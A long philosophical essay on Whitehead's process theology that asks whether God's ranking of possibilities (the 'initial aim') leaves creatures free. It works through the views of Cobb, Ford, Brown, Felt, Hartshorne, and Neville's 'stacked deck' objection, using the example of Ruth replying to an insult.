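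Cobb admits that "no single scale for the evaluation of beauty is possible", because massiveness and intensity do not always increase together. He still thinks many comparisons are obvious, and that one ideal, a harmonious balance of maximum massiveness and maximum intensity, applies in every case. But he says there are no universal rights and wrongs between people who cling to simpler harmonies and people who would risk them for something more complex.

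This is hard to reconcile with "the best for that impasse". If the question is more massive and the retort more intense, neither is better in both respects. In such a *partial order*, as mathematicians call it, some pairs have no ranking, and there may be several options that nothing beats instead of one that beats all the others. To get a single best option, God would need some way to weigh massiveness against intensity, and the present moment against the future. Cobb says that even in God there must be tension between nearer and more remote intensities. He attributes the conflicts between people's ideals to human finitude, so he presumably thinks God has a complete ranking. But then the ranking includes decisions about these trade-offs that the standard of beauty alone doesn't settle. If God left some trade-offs open, Ruth's moment might face two unbeaten replies and could choose either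 without falling short.

### When the best is bad

The word "impasse" suggests a situation with no good way out, and Whitehead immediately considers that case. He says that if the best is bad, one can personify God's ruthlessness as Atè, the Greek goddess of mischief. He adds, "The chaff is burnt," and compares God's part in this to the remorseless working of things in Greek and Buddhist thought.

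Suppose Ruth has slept for only three hours, has met criticism with sarcasm for twenty years, and loathes this colleague. A sincere question may then be too unlike what her moment inherits for the moment to feel it at all. The best remaining option might be a sulky silence, which would still rank first because a ranking gives only the order of the options, not how good each one is. So even if every occasion followed its aim perfectly, the world could contain a great deal of misery, particularly at first, while occasions were still inheriting a bad past.

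The best option can also be bad in another way. The aim takes the future into account, so the option that is best overall may be painful for the occasion that has to realize it. Ruth's moment might have to undergo the humiliation so that later moments go better. The passage allows both cases, and Whitehead doesn't say which he means. He does say that God's valuation is inexorable in aiming at "order", which he defines as a society that permits intense experience through well-adjusted contrasts. God does not relax this standard for an occasion that starts in a bad position.

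God's influence may consist only of offering possibilities, but it is not entirely gentle. Whitehead's God can't offer what the past has ruled out and doesn't soften the ranking of possibilities out of sympathy, since the primordial nature feels none.

Timing matters too. Whitehead writes on page 223 that "Insistence on birth at the wrong season is the trick of evil." Something new that arrives in the wrong company mostly obstructs, and later occasions must work to remove the obstruction. He expects the eventual advance to be richer for the delay, because a thing can obstruct only through some positive contribution of its own. That seems too hopeful, since a thing can have something to contribute and never get the chance. But his point about timing applies to Ruth. In front of a full meeting, the colleague may hear her sincere question as sarcasm and repeat the insult more loudly, whereas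 in the corridor an hour later the same question could end the quarrel.

### How can an unchanging valuation suit a new situation?

If an option's rank depends on the situation, it is hard to see how God can have settled it timelessly. Whitehead says on page 44 that God's envisagement of eternal objects does not directly relate him "to the given course of history". Yet he says on page 40 that this same valuation gives each eternal object a definite relevance to each concrescence. Ford illustrates the difficulty with water, which living things need but can drown in. As a pure form, water is neither good nor bad. Its value depends on which conditions arise, and a timeless valuation can't take that into account.

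One answer is Cobb's eternal ordering, in which God grades the options separately for every possible situation. The sincere question has one grade for a tired Ruth in a full meeting and another for a rested Ruth in the corridor. God's appraisal therefore includes the season, and the ranking of replies to the colleague's insult has always existed.

William Christian denies that there is any such eternal ordering. He writes that eternal objects have "togetherness but not gradations of importance" in the primordial nature, and that an ordering arises only in relation to particular occasions. Brown (1972), in *Freedom and Faithfulness In Whitehead's God*, quotes this and replies that God's particular rankings would be capricious unless they followed some general standard. Whitehead's standard is beauty. Brown argues that, given this standard and knowledge of all possibilities, the rankings are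 implicit before any event takes place.

His analogy is a pilgrim, Ahmad of Afghanistan, travelling to Mecca. If Ahmad could imagine every circumstance that might arise on the way, he could rank his options at every crossroads before leaving home. He would still have to make each turn when he reached it, and preferring in the abstract to turn south at Damascus is not the same as turning south there.

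The analogy is of limited help because Ahmad has one destination and can judge every road by whether it gets him there. Strength of beauty has several components and, on Cobb's account, no single scale. So besides the standard and the knowledge, God needs a way to weigh the components against each other. If God settles these trade-offs once for all, Brown is right that the ordering is eternal. If God settles them afresh for each occasion, Christian is closer to the truth, but Brown's charge of caprice is harder to answer. This difficulty gives some reason to prefer Brown's view, though one timeless choice of trade-offs may be just as arbitrary as many separate ones.

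Whitehead also holds, on page 46, that no class contains all the eternal objects, because any class of them gives rise to further ones outside it. So God cannot have worked through a finished list, but a rule can apply to cases that no finished list contains. The eternal ordering is therefore easier to understand as a rule of judgment than as a table of results.

Particulars raise a different problem, because Whitehead denies that general terms can fully describe anything actual. He says on page 229 that the link between ancient Rome and European history is more than a contrast between a sort of city and the history of a sort of continent, because it joins *that* Rome to *that* Europe. If God orders only forms, that ordering must treat two situations alike whenever they share all their forms. James Felt (1974), in *The Temporality of Divine Freedom*, objects that such a God loves only the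 sort of thing a person is. Whitehead once remarked that someone eating apple tart enjoys the sort of taste, and Felt answers that the person enjoys the tart itself.

Felt's objection is a good point about love, but a much weaker one against the ranking. Whitehead's standard measures emotions, intensities and patterns, all of which he counts among the eternal objects. If two moments matched in every such respect, it would be odd for God to rank their options differently.

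### A computer, or a succession of experiences?

Brown defends the eternal ordering but not Whitehead's view that God is a single actual entity who makes a single decision. Brown says such a God "is like a computer which mechanically works out its primordial programming" as data arrive from the world. On that view, God would have nothing left to decide when the colleague insults Ruth.

Brown thinks a God of this kind could not be *faithful*, because being faithful means keeping to a commitment again and again while free to abandon it. His objection isn't to the quality of the aims, since a program could rank Ruth's replies perfectly well. He imagines a hero named Crysius who irrevocably turns himself into a ray of sunlight to warm his people. Later generations can be grateful for what he did, but as a ray of sunlight he can't be faithful to anyone.

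According to Felt, Ford replied to the computer comparison by saying that God's decision is outside time, not made in the remote past and then carried out, and that it becomes definite as the world supplies cases for it to apply to. This helps counter the picture of a program written long ago. It does less to counter Brown's point about faithfulness, since there is still only one decision. By 1981, Ford had also given up the view of God he was defending in this reply.

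Cobb later proposes that God is a *living person*, a succession of experiences somewhat as Ruth is. Since an occasion can affect others only once it is complete, Cobb argues that a God who influences the world must have many finished experiences instead of one that never ends. In each experience, God takes in the world as it is at that point and forms particular aims for the occasions about to begin. These aims change while God's general aim at beauty stays the same, much as a person with one lasting goal makes different plans on different days. Unlike a human, God forgets nothing from one experience to the next.

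This version keeps the eternal ordering, which God repeats without change. Cobb compares this to gazing at a work of art, which people call one act even if it consists of many. He accepts that God would need at least as many experiences per second as an electron has. He calls this unimaginable, but no more so than much of physics.

Brown also accepts that God has a succession of experiences, and uses this to make room for God's faithfulness. On this view, God could adopt a new scale of values at any moment but freely keeps the old one. Felt replies that if God always remakes the same ordering of pure possibilities, the succession adds no decision about any particular occasion. Ruth's three replies would keep the same order. Felt places God's freedom in how strongly God feels in response to each occasion, so God could care more or less intensely about Ruth's moment while the order of her replies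 stayed fixed.

This reply works better against Brown than against Cobb, whose God takes account of the actual situation in forming each aim. But Ford has a different objection to any succession of divine experiences. Each one would have to take in the whole of space at once, and so would pick out a single present moment for the entire universe, which special relativity does not allow. Ford thinks giving up the succession would be a smaller loss than giving up the physics.

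His own alternative locates God's activity in the future. From each standpoint about to become present, God feels the whole past that leads up to it, combines that past in every possible way, and values each result. The new occasion takes over this activity and settles on one outcome, which God cannot do for it. The possibilities God ranks are therefore *real possibilities*, ways of unifying this particular past, rather than pure forms that might suit any past.

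Ford's account directly explains why the ranking fits Ruth's situation and why it contains many options. But it requires something in the future to be active already, which Ford admits is very counterintuitive. Ford's God could also give Ruth's moment exactly the same ranking as the fixed ordering Cobb first described, with the question first, silence second and the retort last. Since the aims need not differ, Ford's account can be better only if it makes more sense of how God responds to events.

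## Can an occasion reject an aim it may not know it has?

An occasion can realize a possibility other than the one God ranks highest. God's ideal for Ruth's moment may be a sincere question about what is weak in her report, but the moment may begin a retort instead. Process theologians usually describe this as a freedom to decline. *Human Coercion* (Basinger, 1986) quotes Cobb and Griffin as saying that a subject may actualize God's aim or "choose among other real possibilities open to it". It also quotes Ford, who writes that God's persuasion takes effect only so far as the occasion reaffirms the aim for itself.

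Ruth's moment cannot hear an offer, think about it and say no, as "declining" suggests. It lasts about a tenth of a second, has no awareness of an offer, and does not exist until it has the aim. The question is clearer if we separate receiving an aim, modifying it, and ending up with something other than the ideal.

### Receiving, modifying and falling short

No occasion can refuse to receive an aim, because without one it would not occur. Whitehead gives a rule on page 239 of *Process and Reality* that supports this: "The actualities have to be felt, while the pure potentials can be dismissed." An occasion has to feel every actual entity in its world, if only faintly, but it can shut out a possibility completely. God is an actual entity, so if the rule covers God, Ruth's moment has to feel God somehow. The sincere question is only a possibility, so the moment can dismiss it.

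Every occasion modifies its aim by narrowing the alternatives to one outcome, even when it does exactly what God would prefer. If God has left Ruth's tone of voice open, her occasion modifies the aim by settling on a dry tone, without rejecting the aim.

Falling short concerns only the outcome, so Ruth's moment falls short if it ends in something God ranked lower than the question. Oomen (2018), in *God's Power and Almightiness in Whitehead's Thought*, compares God to an orchestra conductor, who makes the musicians feel how a piece could go but plays none of it. The performance may be worse than the conductor hoped. Oomen adds that, unlike God, a conductor does not bring the musicians into existence. God's role in bringing occasions into existence is the most difficult part of the account.

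### Where a departure enters

Ruth's moment can depart from God's aim because it need not share God's valuation of the sincere question. On page 246, Whitehead calls its feeling of God "sympathetic", which suggests it begins by feeling the question much as God does. But he calls the valuation it derives from this feeling "autonomous".

According to page 241, a valuation settles how a possibility enters the occasion's later feelings and raises or lowers its importance there. Suppose Ruth's moment values the question a little lower than God does. The question then has less effect when the moment combines it with its inherited anger, so the anger keeps more of its strength. In the next phase, that anger affects how the moment feels the question, which may now seem like giving in.

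Each phase has its own version of the aim, and the feelings in that phase have to conform to it. Valuations change the aim and, according to Whitehead, also result from it, so a small early difference can grow. By the end, the retort may dominate and the question may be a faint part of the background. This happens without the moment considering God's aim as a whole and turning it down. Whitehead does speak on page 86 of an occasion admitting or rejecting a lure, and calls this its "originative decision". But such a rejection can consist entirely of giving some feelings more weight than others.

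Whitehead calls the subject the "autonomous master" of its concrescence, and he adds on page 245 that self-determination is "always imaginative in its origin". The occasion has no choice about what has already happened, so its independence comes from how it feels what could be.

This independence has limits. Whitehead says that an occasion's valuations must allow its feelings to combine into one experience, must fit with one another, and must serve an aim at intensity, both now and in the relevant future. The last condition means that even a moment that departs from God's aim still seeks intensity, though it can give the future less weight than God does. Whitehead writes on page 27 that "the greater part of morality hinges on the determination of relevance in the future." If Ruth's moment gives little weight to the rest of the meeting, a retort may well look like the better choice. Refusing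 an aim would then often mean looking less far ahead. This account fits angry retorts well but despair badly, since a despairing person often seems to want less experience of any kind.

Whitehead ties responsibility to how the subject modifies its aim, so Ruth's moment is responsible for the weight it gave to the anger and the question. He adds on page 222 that a subject is also responsible, derivatively, for the consequences of what it has become.

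### From electrons to people

Most occasions can do almost none of this. On pages 177–178, Whitehead sorts occasions into four grades, without sharp boundaries. The lowest are in so-called empty space, the next in the histories of lifeless things such as electrons, the third in living things, and the highest in things with conscious knowledge.

Whitehead says that inorganic occasions are "merely what the causal past allows them to be". This seems to contradict his ninth category, which holds that earlier factors settle everything they can but always leave something for the occasion to decide. He reconciles the two by saying that what remains is negligible as far as anyone can observe. One electron's decisions make no noticeable difference by themselves, but together with all other decisions, including God's, they help make up the part of history that nobody could derive from what came before.

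An electron's feelings are so simple that God can presumably offer it little except a repetition of its past. Following the aim is then nearly the same as following the past, so it would be misleading to think of the electron as especially obedient.

Freedom increases with intensity. An occasion that feels many things in contrast with one another has more ways to combine them, and its own valuations affect more of the result. "Life is a bid for freedom," Whitehead writes on page 104, and he counts an organism as alive to the extent that physical inheritance cannot explain its reactions. He admits that the evidence about single cells is extremely slight. A biologist could also reply that an unexplained reaction may have an ordinary physical cause that nobody has found yet.

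Whitehead thinks having a lasting self limits a person's freedom, because the line of inheritance that makes Ruth one person also ties each of her moments to the earlier ones. He remarks that an enduring soul need be no more original than a stone. Human moments are freer because they are more complex, and because some of them are conscious.

A conscious moment can feel what might be the case but is not. Ruth can notice that she is about to snap but has not yet done so. Whitehead says on pages 272–273 that such a feeling strengthens the emotion attached to a possibility and can change the subjective aim. He also insists that purposes are already at work when consciousness arises, so consciousness can correct a choice but does not begin it.

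In *Divine Lures*, a reply to a reader who asked for a very simple definition of God's aims, Cobb (2003) describes a decision made with little deliberation. A car cuts in front of a driver while another follows close behind her. Braking would be dangerous, so she swerves into the next lane and speeds up. Afterwards she can list her options and show that this was the best one, but at the time she could not have put any of them into words. Cobb says this was a decision and not a simple reflex.

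The example shows that a very fast response can be intelligent, but not that the past left the response open, since years of driving might explain it just as well. Cobb argues more generally that large decisions are made up of small ones. Choosing a college, for example, consists of countless choices about which catalogues to read and how attentively to listen. He thinks that if nobody decides anything moment by moment, nobody decides anything at all. This follows only if a decision must be something that the past leaves open. Many philosophers deny that, and would say that a student who weighs her reasons for months has decided on a college even if each step followed from the one before.

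### What a refusal does to the next aim

Suppose Ruth's moment does begin the retort. A tenth of a second later, the next moment inherits a stronger anger and a mouth already forming the first word. According to pages 276–277, later occasions tend to reproduce a feeling that an earlier occasion valued upward and lose one that it valued downward. The retort therefore gains momentum, while Ruth's curiosity about whether the colleague has a point begins to fade.

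God's next aim has to suit this new situation. After half an insult, the sincere question may no longer fit, and the best thing left may be to break off. In *Religion in the Making*, Whitehead wrote that every act leaves the world with "a deeper or a fainter impress of God", and enlarges or diminishes the ideals that God presents next. In terms of his later system, God's ordering of possibilities never changes, so diminished ideals must mean that the world can now take up less of that ordering. This is not a punishment, since God's primordial nature feels no hatred for what happens.

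When an ideal is diminished, the best remaining option is worse than the best one before, though there may be just as many options. Once Ruth has snapped at the colleague, for example, she can apologize, which she had no reason to do before.

A rejected possibility can also affect the occasion that rejects it. Whitehead says on pages 226–227 that what an occasion excludes still affects the emotion with which it feels the rest, so that a feeling "retains the impress of what it might have been, but is not". So the next moment may sense the dismissed question both through God and through the moment that dismissed it. This might help explain why people sometimes stop partway through a cutting remark.

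Refusals can also accumulate. If Ruth has answered criticism with sarcasm for twenty years, many moments have valued sarcasm upward, and each has made the next a little more likely to do the same. Oomen is hopeful about such cases and compares God's influence to gravity. Wind or a child's throw may lift snow into the air, but it ends up on the ground because gravity never stops. Oomen argues that no opposing force can outlast an everlasting God in the same way. But gravity always pulls snow toward the same ground, whereas God's aim changes with every outcome. God's persistence means that Ruth will always have some best option, but not that she will get back the one she lost. Oomen agrees that nothing guarantees the outcome God seeks.

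### Who does the rejecting?

So far we have treated Ruth's moment as able to value the question differently from God. But God's aim makes the moment a subject and supplies its first standard of value, so it is hard to see what in the moment could disagree with God.

If the moment judges by the standard it got from God, it ought to agree with God. If its inherited anger decides the matter, the past produced the retort and the moment was only where it happened. The finished moment has a character of its own, but it doesn't exist until the decision is over. And if nothing decides the matter, the retort looks like an accident.

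Whitehead replies that the chooser and the choice are one thing. He calls an occasion a *subject-superject* because it is both what has the experience and what results from it. He writes on page 222 that its feelings "are what they are in order that their subject may be what it is". He borrows Spinoza's term *causa sui*, or cause of itself, to mean that an occasion's own process is the reason for how it feels what it feels and for which lures it allows to take effect.

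This gives a partial answer. According to page 224, a new occasion could not make its decisions before the novelties that arise in the course of its concrescence. So Ruth's moment rejects the question as the subject it has become by then, not as the subject God's aim first constituted. As the moment combines its feelings, it comes to contain things that neither God nor the past supplied separately. For example, it may feel the anger and the question together as a choice between winning and learning something. On page 244, Whitehead describes an occasion as completing itself by "self-criticism of its own incomplete phases". The standard by which Ruth's moment judges the question has developed along with the moment.

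That seems coherent, but it only moves the problem to a later phase. If the combined feelings fix what the occasion makes of them, God and the past have together settled the outcome. Whitehead holds that the feelings do not fix this. On pages 47–48 he says that each occasion has a free beginning, in God's valuation, and a free conclusion, in its own decision, and that nobody can trace either to earlier factors that determine it.

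Suppose two moments had exactly the same past and the same aim, but one asked the question and the other snapped. Whitehead thinks this could never happen, because no two occasions arise from the same universe. Even so, we can ask what would explain the difference. Self-causation can't explain it, because in both cases the answer is that the moment caused itself to decide as it did. Self-causation does tell us whose decision each was, and that is enough for the ontological principle, which allows the occasion itself to count as a reason.

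Franklin (2000), in *God and Creativity*, thinks Whitehead's view offers more than this. He says free decisions are not wholly the product of prior causes, but they have a purpose, so they are "neither purely arbitrary nor beyond understanding". Ruth's moment snaps in order to hit back, which anyone can understand. But asking the question would have been just as easy to understand, as an attempt to learn something. The moment decides which of these purposes wins, so the winning purpose can't be the reason it decided that way. Franklin is right that a retort, unlike a twitch, makes sense afterwards, but this doesn't explain why the retort happened.

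Whitehead might not want any further explanation of the decision, because if something else explained it completely, it would no longer belong to the occasion. His evidence is that people approve of themselves, blame themselves and feel responsible. He says on page 47 that this part of experience is "too large to be put aside merely as misconstruction". But people usually feel responsible for stretches of conduct that last much longer than a tenth of a second, and someone whose every choice had sufficient prior causes might feel exactly the same way. The experience is a good reason to look for a theory of freedom, but it gives no special support to self-causation.

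### How could anyone recognize an aim?

An occasion can follow its aim or depart from it without recognizing the aim, because most of the process is unconscious. For the occasion to be responsible, Whitehead's account requires only that it felt a possibility and gave it some weight, whereas people usually blame someone for ignoring advice only if that person could have known about it.

A person who wants to do what God would prefer has to identify it, though, and Whitehead's theory of consciousness makes that harder. Consciousness requires combined conceptual and physical feelings, so it comes late in the process. He warns on page 173 that "clearness in consciousness is no evidence for primitiveness in the genetic process", and thinks the opposite is closer to the truth. So if Ruth clearly notices an urge to ask what is wrong with her report, that urge probably already mixes God's valuation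 with the moment's own and with her habits.

Whitehead also says on page 85 that no occasion can be conscious of its own satisfaction, or result, because this knowledge would be one more ingredient and would change the satisfaction. Only later occasions can judge whether an earlier one did well.

Any evidence about aims must therefore be indirect. Cobb quotes Whitehead's claim in *Religion in the Making* that religion offers evidence for "a rightness in things, partially conformed to and partially disregarded". The phrase describes fairly well how it might feel to live in a world where occasions receive aims and sometimes depart from them. But Cobb notes that Whitehead did not think religious experience shows that God is personal.

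In his reply to the reader, Cobb starts from the same idea, that people sense some ways of acting are better than others, whatever they themselves prefer. He considers the explanation that a tribe trains its children to act in ways that help it survive. He argues that this explanation is incomplete, because people can distinguish what is right from what their community expects. But Ruth has belonged to several communities. Her family may have taught her never to let an insult pass, and her profession to welcome criticism. If she senses that one of them is wrong, that feeling may come from the other, or from her own reflection. Cobb claims only that the theistic explanation is plausible, and he notes that Buddhists, Confucians and Taoists recognize a similar rightness without tracing it to such a God.

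Cobb also says that this rightness is specific to each situation. Following it may mean breaking a principle that people once based on the same kind of intuition, so Ruth can't test her inclination against a rule such as "never answer an insult". He says that sometimes several decisions are equally good, and God's call may just be to choose quickly. This is sensible advice, but it makes telling which inclination came from God even harder.

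Looking back may help a little in recognizing the aim. Cobb says that if an occasion falls short, the ideal lingers as a sense of missed opportunity. He connects this with *hamartia*, a New Testament word usually translated as "sin" but more accurately meaning "missing the mark." If Ruth snaps and then feels she has missed something, that feeling may be a trace of the question she could have asked. But if her family taught her to hit back, she might feel much the same after asking the question politely. She can tell from her regret that she fell short of some standard, but not where the standard came from.

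Comfort doesn't show which option is God's either. Oomen points out that God's lure is one among many, that the others come from the past, and that God's may be the least pleasant. A smoker with a cigarette at hand may know that quitting is best and still find it very hard. In the Bible, Jonah hears God's call and runs away. It doesn't follow that a painful option is more likely to be God's, since Ruth could also humiliate herself in front of the meeting for no good reason.

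One could instead try to work out from God's character what God would want. Basinger tests this approach on the question of when people may use force, meaning restricting others' actions against their will. He asks whether the God of process theism would use force if that were possible, and finds that process theists answer both ways. They imply that God would not when they praise persuasion as the greatest power. But they imply that God would when they criticize theists who say that God can intervene and chooses not to, to protect human freedom. Griffin, for example, objects that such a God should at least have given Hitler a heart attack.

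Many of the same writers approve of human force as a last resort, and Cobb defends limited violence against the dictatorship in Nicaragua. Basinger considers two ways of reconciling this with a God who would never use force. The first is that God may value freedom above justice but want people to do the reverse, though Basinger cannot see why the two rankings should differ. The second is that only God may persuade well enough to manage without force. Basinger replies that this doesn't settle whether God's persuasion works better with some human force added than alone.

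The person chairing Ruth's meeting might be able to order the colleague to leave. Even if she knows that God only persuades, she can't tell from that whether God would want her to do it. Basinger observes that what someone can do is separate from what they would approve of in others. He could not feed all the starving people in the world, but he might approve if someone else did. A process theist can answer that God's aims are specific, so sending the colleague out would be right in some meetings and wrong in others. That is a fair answer, but it leaves the chair to rely on her own sense of what is right, which may owe as much to her upbringing as to God.

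## Does ranking the possibilities already decide the outcome?

God has already settled what each of Ruth's possible replies is worth, and her moment begins with a desire for the best one, though it can still end in a retort that God ranked last. In *Creativity and God* (1980), the American philosopher and theologian Robert Neville argues that such a God leaves creatures too little that is their own.

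Neville accepts most of Whitehead's system but wants to remove its God. He mainly objects to the separation of God from creativity, which lets creatures have a power to make themselves that does not come from God. According to Franklin, the most important reason for this separation, for many of Whitehead's followers and probably for Whitehead too, was to protect creatures' freedom. If Neville is right, the separation fails to protect that freedom.

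### The infinitely resourceful persuader

The book collects about a decade of Neville's work on process theologians. He had already made this objection in *The Impossibility of Whitehead's God in Christian Theology* (1970), which prints Ford's replies between its sections.

An occasion has to do something with everything it inherits, so everything it inherits limits what it can become. Neville counts God as an especially important limit because God's contribution sets the initial state of the occasion's aim. He compares God to an overbearing mother who structures all the possibilities and keeps insisting on values she chose arbitrarily. He also thinks people are really free only if they can damn themselves, and that Whitehead's God makes this impossible by giving every creature a lasting place in the divine life.

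A Whiteheadian can answer that nothing has value without limits, as Whitehead argued in 1925, and Neville agrees. But an occasion was supposed to be free because it chooses its own final limits from the possibilities it inherits, and each limit God chooses leaves one fewer for the occasion to choose.

The journal *Process Studies* printed replies to the book in Hartshorne, Cobb and Ford (1980), *Three Responses to Neville’s Creativity and God*. Hartshorne restates the argument there in a stronger form, which depends on how good God is at persuading. If we add a premise about freedom that Neville spelled out the next year, it goes like this:

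1. God sets the value of every possibility open to an occasion, and gives the occasion an aim at the best of them.
2. God has unlimited resources, and so can persuade any occasion to do exactly what its aim calls for.
3. A decision is a creature's own only if the creature can range freely over options that differ in ways that matter.
4. So creatures' decisions are hardly their own.

If God wanted every occasion to do its best and had unlimited resources to persuade it every time, no occasion would ever fall short, and every cruelty in history would be the best that its situation allowed. Process theologians reject that conclusion, so they have to deny that God's power to persuade is unlimited.

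They can do so without giving up much. In *The Viability of Whitehead's God for Christian Theology*, the 1970 companion to Neville's paper, Ford credits God with infinite resourcefulness in supplying the world with relevant possibilities. That resourcefulness does not necessarily make God any better at getting the world to adopt them.

Neville also has an argument that doesn't depend on unlimited resources. If God's lure automatically has more hold on an occasion than the occasion's other feelings do, then God limits freedom more than the physical world does. Otherwise, the lure is one influence among several, the occasion is free to choose something of lesser value, and God limits freedom in the same way as everything else. Neville concludes that it makes no sense to say that God persuades while the past coerces, since both enter the occasion as things it has to deal with.

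Ford would choose the second option. He argues that God's ideal persuades because it does not exclude the alternatives, which are "equally capable of realization". That can't mean equally likely, since if Ruth has been sarcastic for twenty years, she will find the retort much easier than the question. But process theologians can accept this option. Most people don't conclude from having a past that they decide nothing, and a God who limited them no more than their past does would not much threaten their freedom. However, God's influence would then look less special than process theologians usually claim.

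### What Hartshorne, Cobb and Ford answered

Hartshorne replies that Neville treats the initial aim as if it were as definite as the final aim. The final aim is the finished occasion itself, whereas the initial aim is only "an outline or sketch", so God can't want the occasion to copy it. God might want Ruth to answer with curiosity, but her moment has to settle how she starts to speak and how much her anger shows. However persuasive God is, the initial aim isn't specific enough for her moment to match it exactly.

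This reply depends on a view of possibility that Whitehead did not share. Cobb (2002) explains in *God & Possibility* that Hartshorne thought possibilities are vague and only actual things are definite. Hartshorne doubted that even a particular shade of a colour could be eternal. For Whitehead, a possibility can be as detailed as one likes and still be only possible until something realizes it. Whitehead's God could therefore offer Ruth's moment a reply complete down to the tremor in her voice. Combining Hartshorne's reply with Whitehead's eternal objects requires another reason to think that the aim leaves details open, such as Whitehead's remark that it comes with indeterminations.

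Even then, the reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that the moment adds something God did not supply. But if God could always keep the moment within the outline, Ruth would be free to choose how to ask her question but not free to snap, which is less freedom than people usually think they have.

Cobb argues that God gives creatures their freedom. He says most philosophers assume that whatever happens either follows from the past or is random, and neither would make anyone responsible. On Whitehead's view, an occasion can also respond to possibilities that go beyond its past. Because God has ordered these possibilities by how well they suit the situation, the response isn't random either. Cobb writes that without God's call "there would be nothing to decide about". He says the decision may be "self-damning or heroically responsive", so he evidently thinks Whitehead's account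 passes Neville's test.

Cobb is right that a moment with no alternatives has nothing to decide. Ford had made a similar point in 1970, arguing that the aim can't leave an occasion nothing to choose if the aim is what makes choosing possible. But something can make a choice possible and also restrict it. A ballot paper lets people vote but also limits whom they can vote for. So God could give Ruth's moment some freedom, but very little.

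Ford's 1980 reply gives an early version of his view that God is active in the future. He holds that the creativity in each region of space and time is first God's and then the new occasion's. God and the occasion never act in the same place at the same time, so they can't compete for the same decision.

This division of labour is clear, but it may leave the occasion with the less interesting part. Ford says that God unifies the past as far as possible without making "arbitrary determinations", which are left to the creature. If these decisions really are arbitrary, it may matter little who makes them.

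### A stacked deck

Neville (1981) makes much the same complaint in *Concerning Creativity and God*. He grants that on Ford's view the creature makes the final decision. But if God arranges the possibilities "down to the last step before definiteness", the creature can do little more than ratify the arrangement. A free decision, he argues, must be the person's own and have "a free range over significant options". He finds the same fault in Cobb's God, even if the lure is vague enough for the creature to alter or fill in, and the objection would apply to Hartshorne's outline too. God's love doesn't answer the objection, because Neville is asking whether creatures have enough independence to respond responsibly. He concludes that process theologians hand human freedom "a stacked deck, more stacked than experience indicates".

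The number of steps God takes before the creature decides matters less than how different the remaining options are. If a hiring committee cuts two hundred applicants to two, the director still has a serious decision when the two are very different, but the committee has made it for her when they are nearly identical. If both the sincere question and the retort remain open to Ruth's moment, its decision could change the rest of the meeting. If it can choose only the tone of voice, Neville is right. Ford's 1980 wording suggests something close to this narrow case, but his later version leaves open every reply that the past allows.

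Neville's appeal to experience is harder to assess. People certainly feel that they face significant options, but they wouldn't notice if God had withheld others. Experience is better evidence against a God who makes the best option overwhelmingly attractive, since people often find the best option unappealing.

Neville also thinks the process account of evil fails. Ford had said that creatures are responsible for evil because they make the final decisions. Neville replies that if evil is one way of resolving the possibilities God offers, God is responsible for evil in the same way and to the same degree as for good. On the graded readings of the aim, a process theologian can answer that God offers the retort with a low value and the question with a high one. That is a real difference, but it depends entirely on God ranking the possibilities.

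On Neville's own view, God creates whatever is spontaneous in each decision, so God's creating and Ruth's deciding are a single act. God doesn't provide an aim or arrange possibilities in advance, and no outside party changes what Ruth would otherwise have decided. Hartshorne compares this to the American philosopher Josiah Royce's idea that people's acts of will are their share of an absolute will. He calls it both sadistic and masochistic, since God would decide how creatures suffer and how God suffers too. Neville answers that this would be true only if God were a separate, bigger agent, something like a person. He accepts that his God is just as responsible, or as little responsible, for evil as for good.

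Neville's view removes interference, because it leaves no one to interfere. But it's hard to see how it gives Ruth a wider range of significant options, which was his own test of freedom. She still has the same replies to choose from, and God creates the spontaneous part of her choice.

### Cobb on how much the aim determines

Cobb later conceded part of Neville's case, though he was answering a different question. In *God & Power* (2001), one of his monthly replies to readers, he considers the objection that the basic order of the universe is too exact and too universal for persuasion to explain. The essay's heading wrongly dates it to May 2011. Its publication line gives May 2001, and the index of the column, Process & Faith's *Ask Dr. Cobb*, lists it between the essays for March and June 2001.

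Cobb answers that the initial aim can determine much of the world's order in exact detail. He says that he and other interpreters have given the opposite impression and should correct it. His examples include the four dimensions of the present cosmos, the physical constants, and the exact location of each occasion. He attributes the general features to God's primordial decision, the only decision that nothing else conditions. On his account, God strictly determines certain limits so that creatures can realize value within them through persuasion. He thinks the impression arose because process thinkers explained many laws of nature as habits of particular kinds of things, and some then tried to explain every uniformity that way. He still denies that God and the past, separately or together, determine exactly what any occasion becomes.

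Cobb's answer implies that a lure can produce results as exact as the identical charge of electrons without attracting them strongly. In his account, God's ordering gives electrons no relevant possibility of varying in charge, so they would all conform even if each felt only the faintest pull.

Cobb thus concedes that God excludes options on a large scale and without consulting anyone. He thinks it is misleading to call this coercion, though that question is part of a wider dispute over whether God can coerce at all. His concession doesn't extend to Ruth's reply, since she could snap at her colleague whether the world had four dimensions or five.

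But it does show that calling God's influence persuasive doesn't guarantee much freedom. If God's ordering can leave an electron only one possible charge, the idea of a lure doesn't rule out an ordering that leaves Ruth only one possible reply. Whitehead's separate rule that something always remains for the occasion to decide does rule that out, but he thinks this remainder is negligible for electrons, so the rule alone doesn't give Ruth much freedom. Her freedom depends on how many significantly different replies God's ordering leaves open, which is what Neville was asking about.

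Cobb (2005), in *Creativity and Initial Aim*, answers a reader who asks whether creatures can be creative at all if they can only succeed or fail at realizing a goal that someone else set. Cobb accepts that God knows which act would bring about the most value. But he thinks the creative act lies in making a possibility actual, because possibilities have no value until something realizes them. He says he feels most creative when the words flow onto the page almost by themselves, and that this feels compatible with responding fully to God. Cobb grants that no creature can improve on God's highest-ranked possibility, but he doesn't find this demeaning. He suggests that his Protestant background may explain why, since Protestants deny that anyone can do more than God asks.

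### Options, values and attraction

Neville's objection and the replies to it run together three powers that God could have separately:

- **Power over options** is the power to fix which possibilities are open, such as whether Ruth's moment could begin a retort at all.
- **Power over values** is the power to fix how good each possibility would be, and so how they rank.
- **Power over attraction** is the power to fix how strongly the best possibility pulls against everything else the moment feels.

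Ranking the possibilities uses only God's power over values and does not by itself decide the outcome. One reply may be best for Ruth in a given moment, and she may still be too angry to give it. To settle the outcome, God would also have to remove every other option or make the best one irresistible. The stacked-deck objection is mainly about which options there are, while the infinitely resourceful persuader has unlimited power over how attractive they are.

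The main readings give God different amounts of each power:

| Reading | Power over options | Power over values | Power over attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim is an outline | God sets broad limits and the occasion supplies the details | Shared, since some standards are eternal and others emerge with events | Limited |
| The aim is a graded set | God excludes most possibilities, and past decisions affect which remain | God ranks every option | God sets only the starting strength |
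| God is the creativity of the future | God forms the options from the past | In Ford's later version, God values every option | Limited, since the occasion makes the final decision |
| God is an infinitely resourceful persuader | God structures all the options | God chooses the values arbitrarily | Unlimited |

On most of these readings, God shares the power over options with creatures. Cobb points out that what is really possible at a given moment depends partly on what people have already done, as with Ruth's years of sarcasm.

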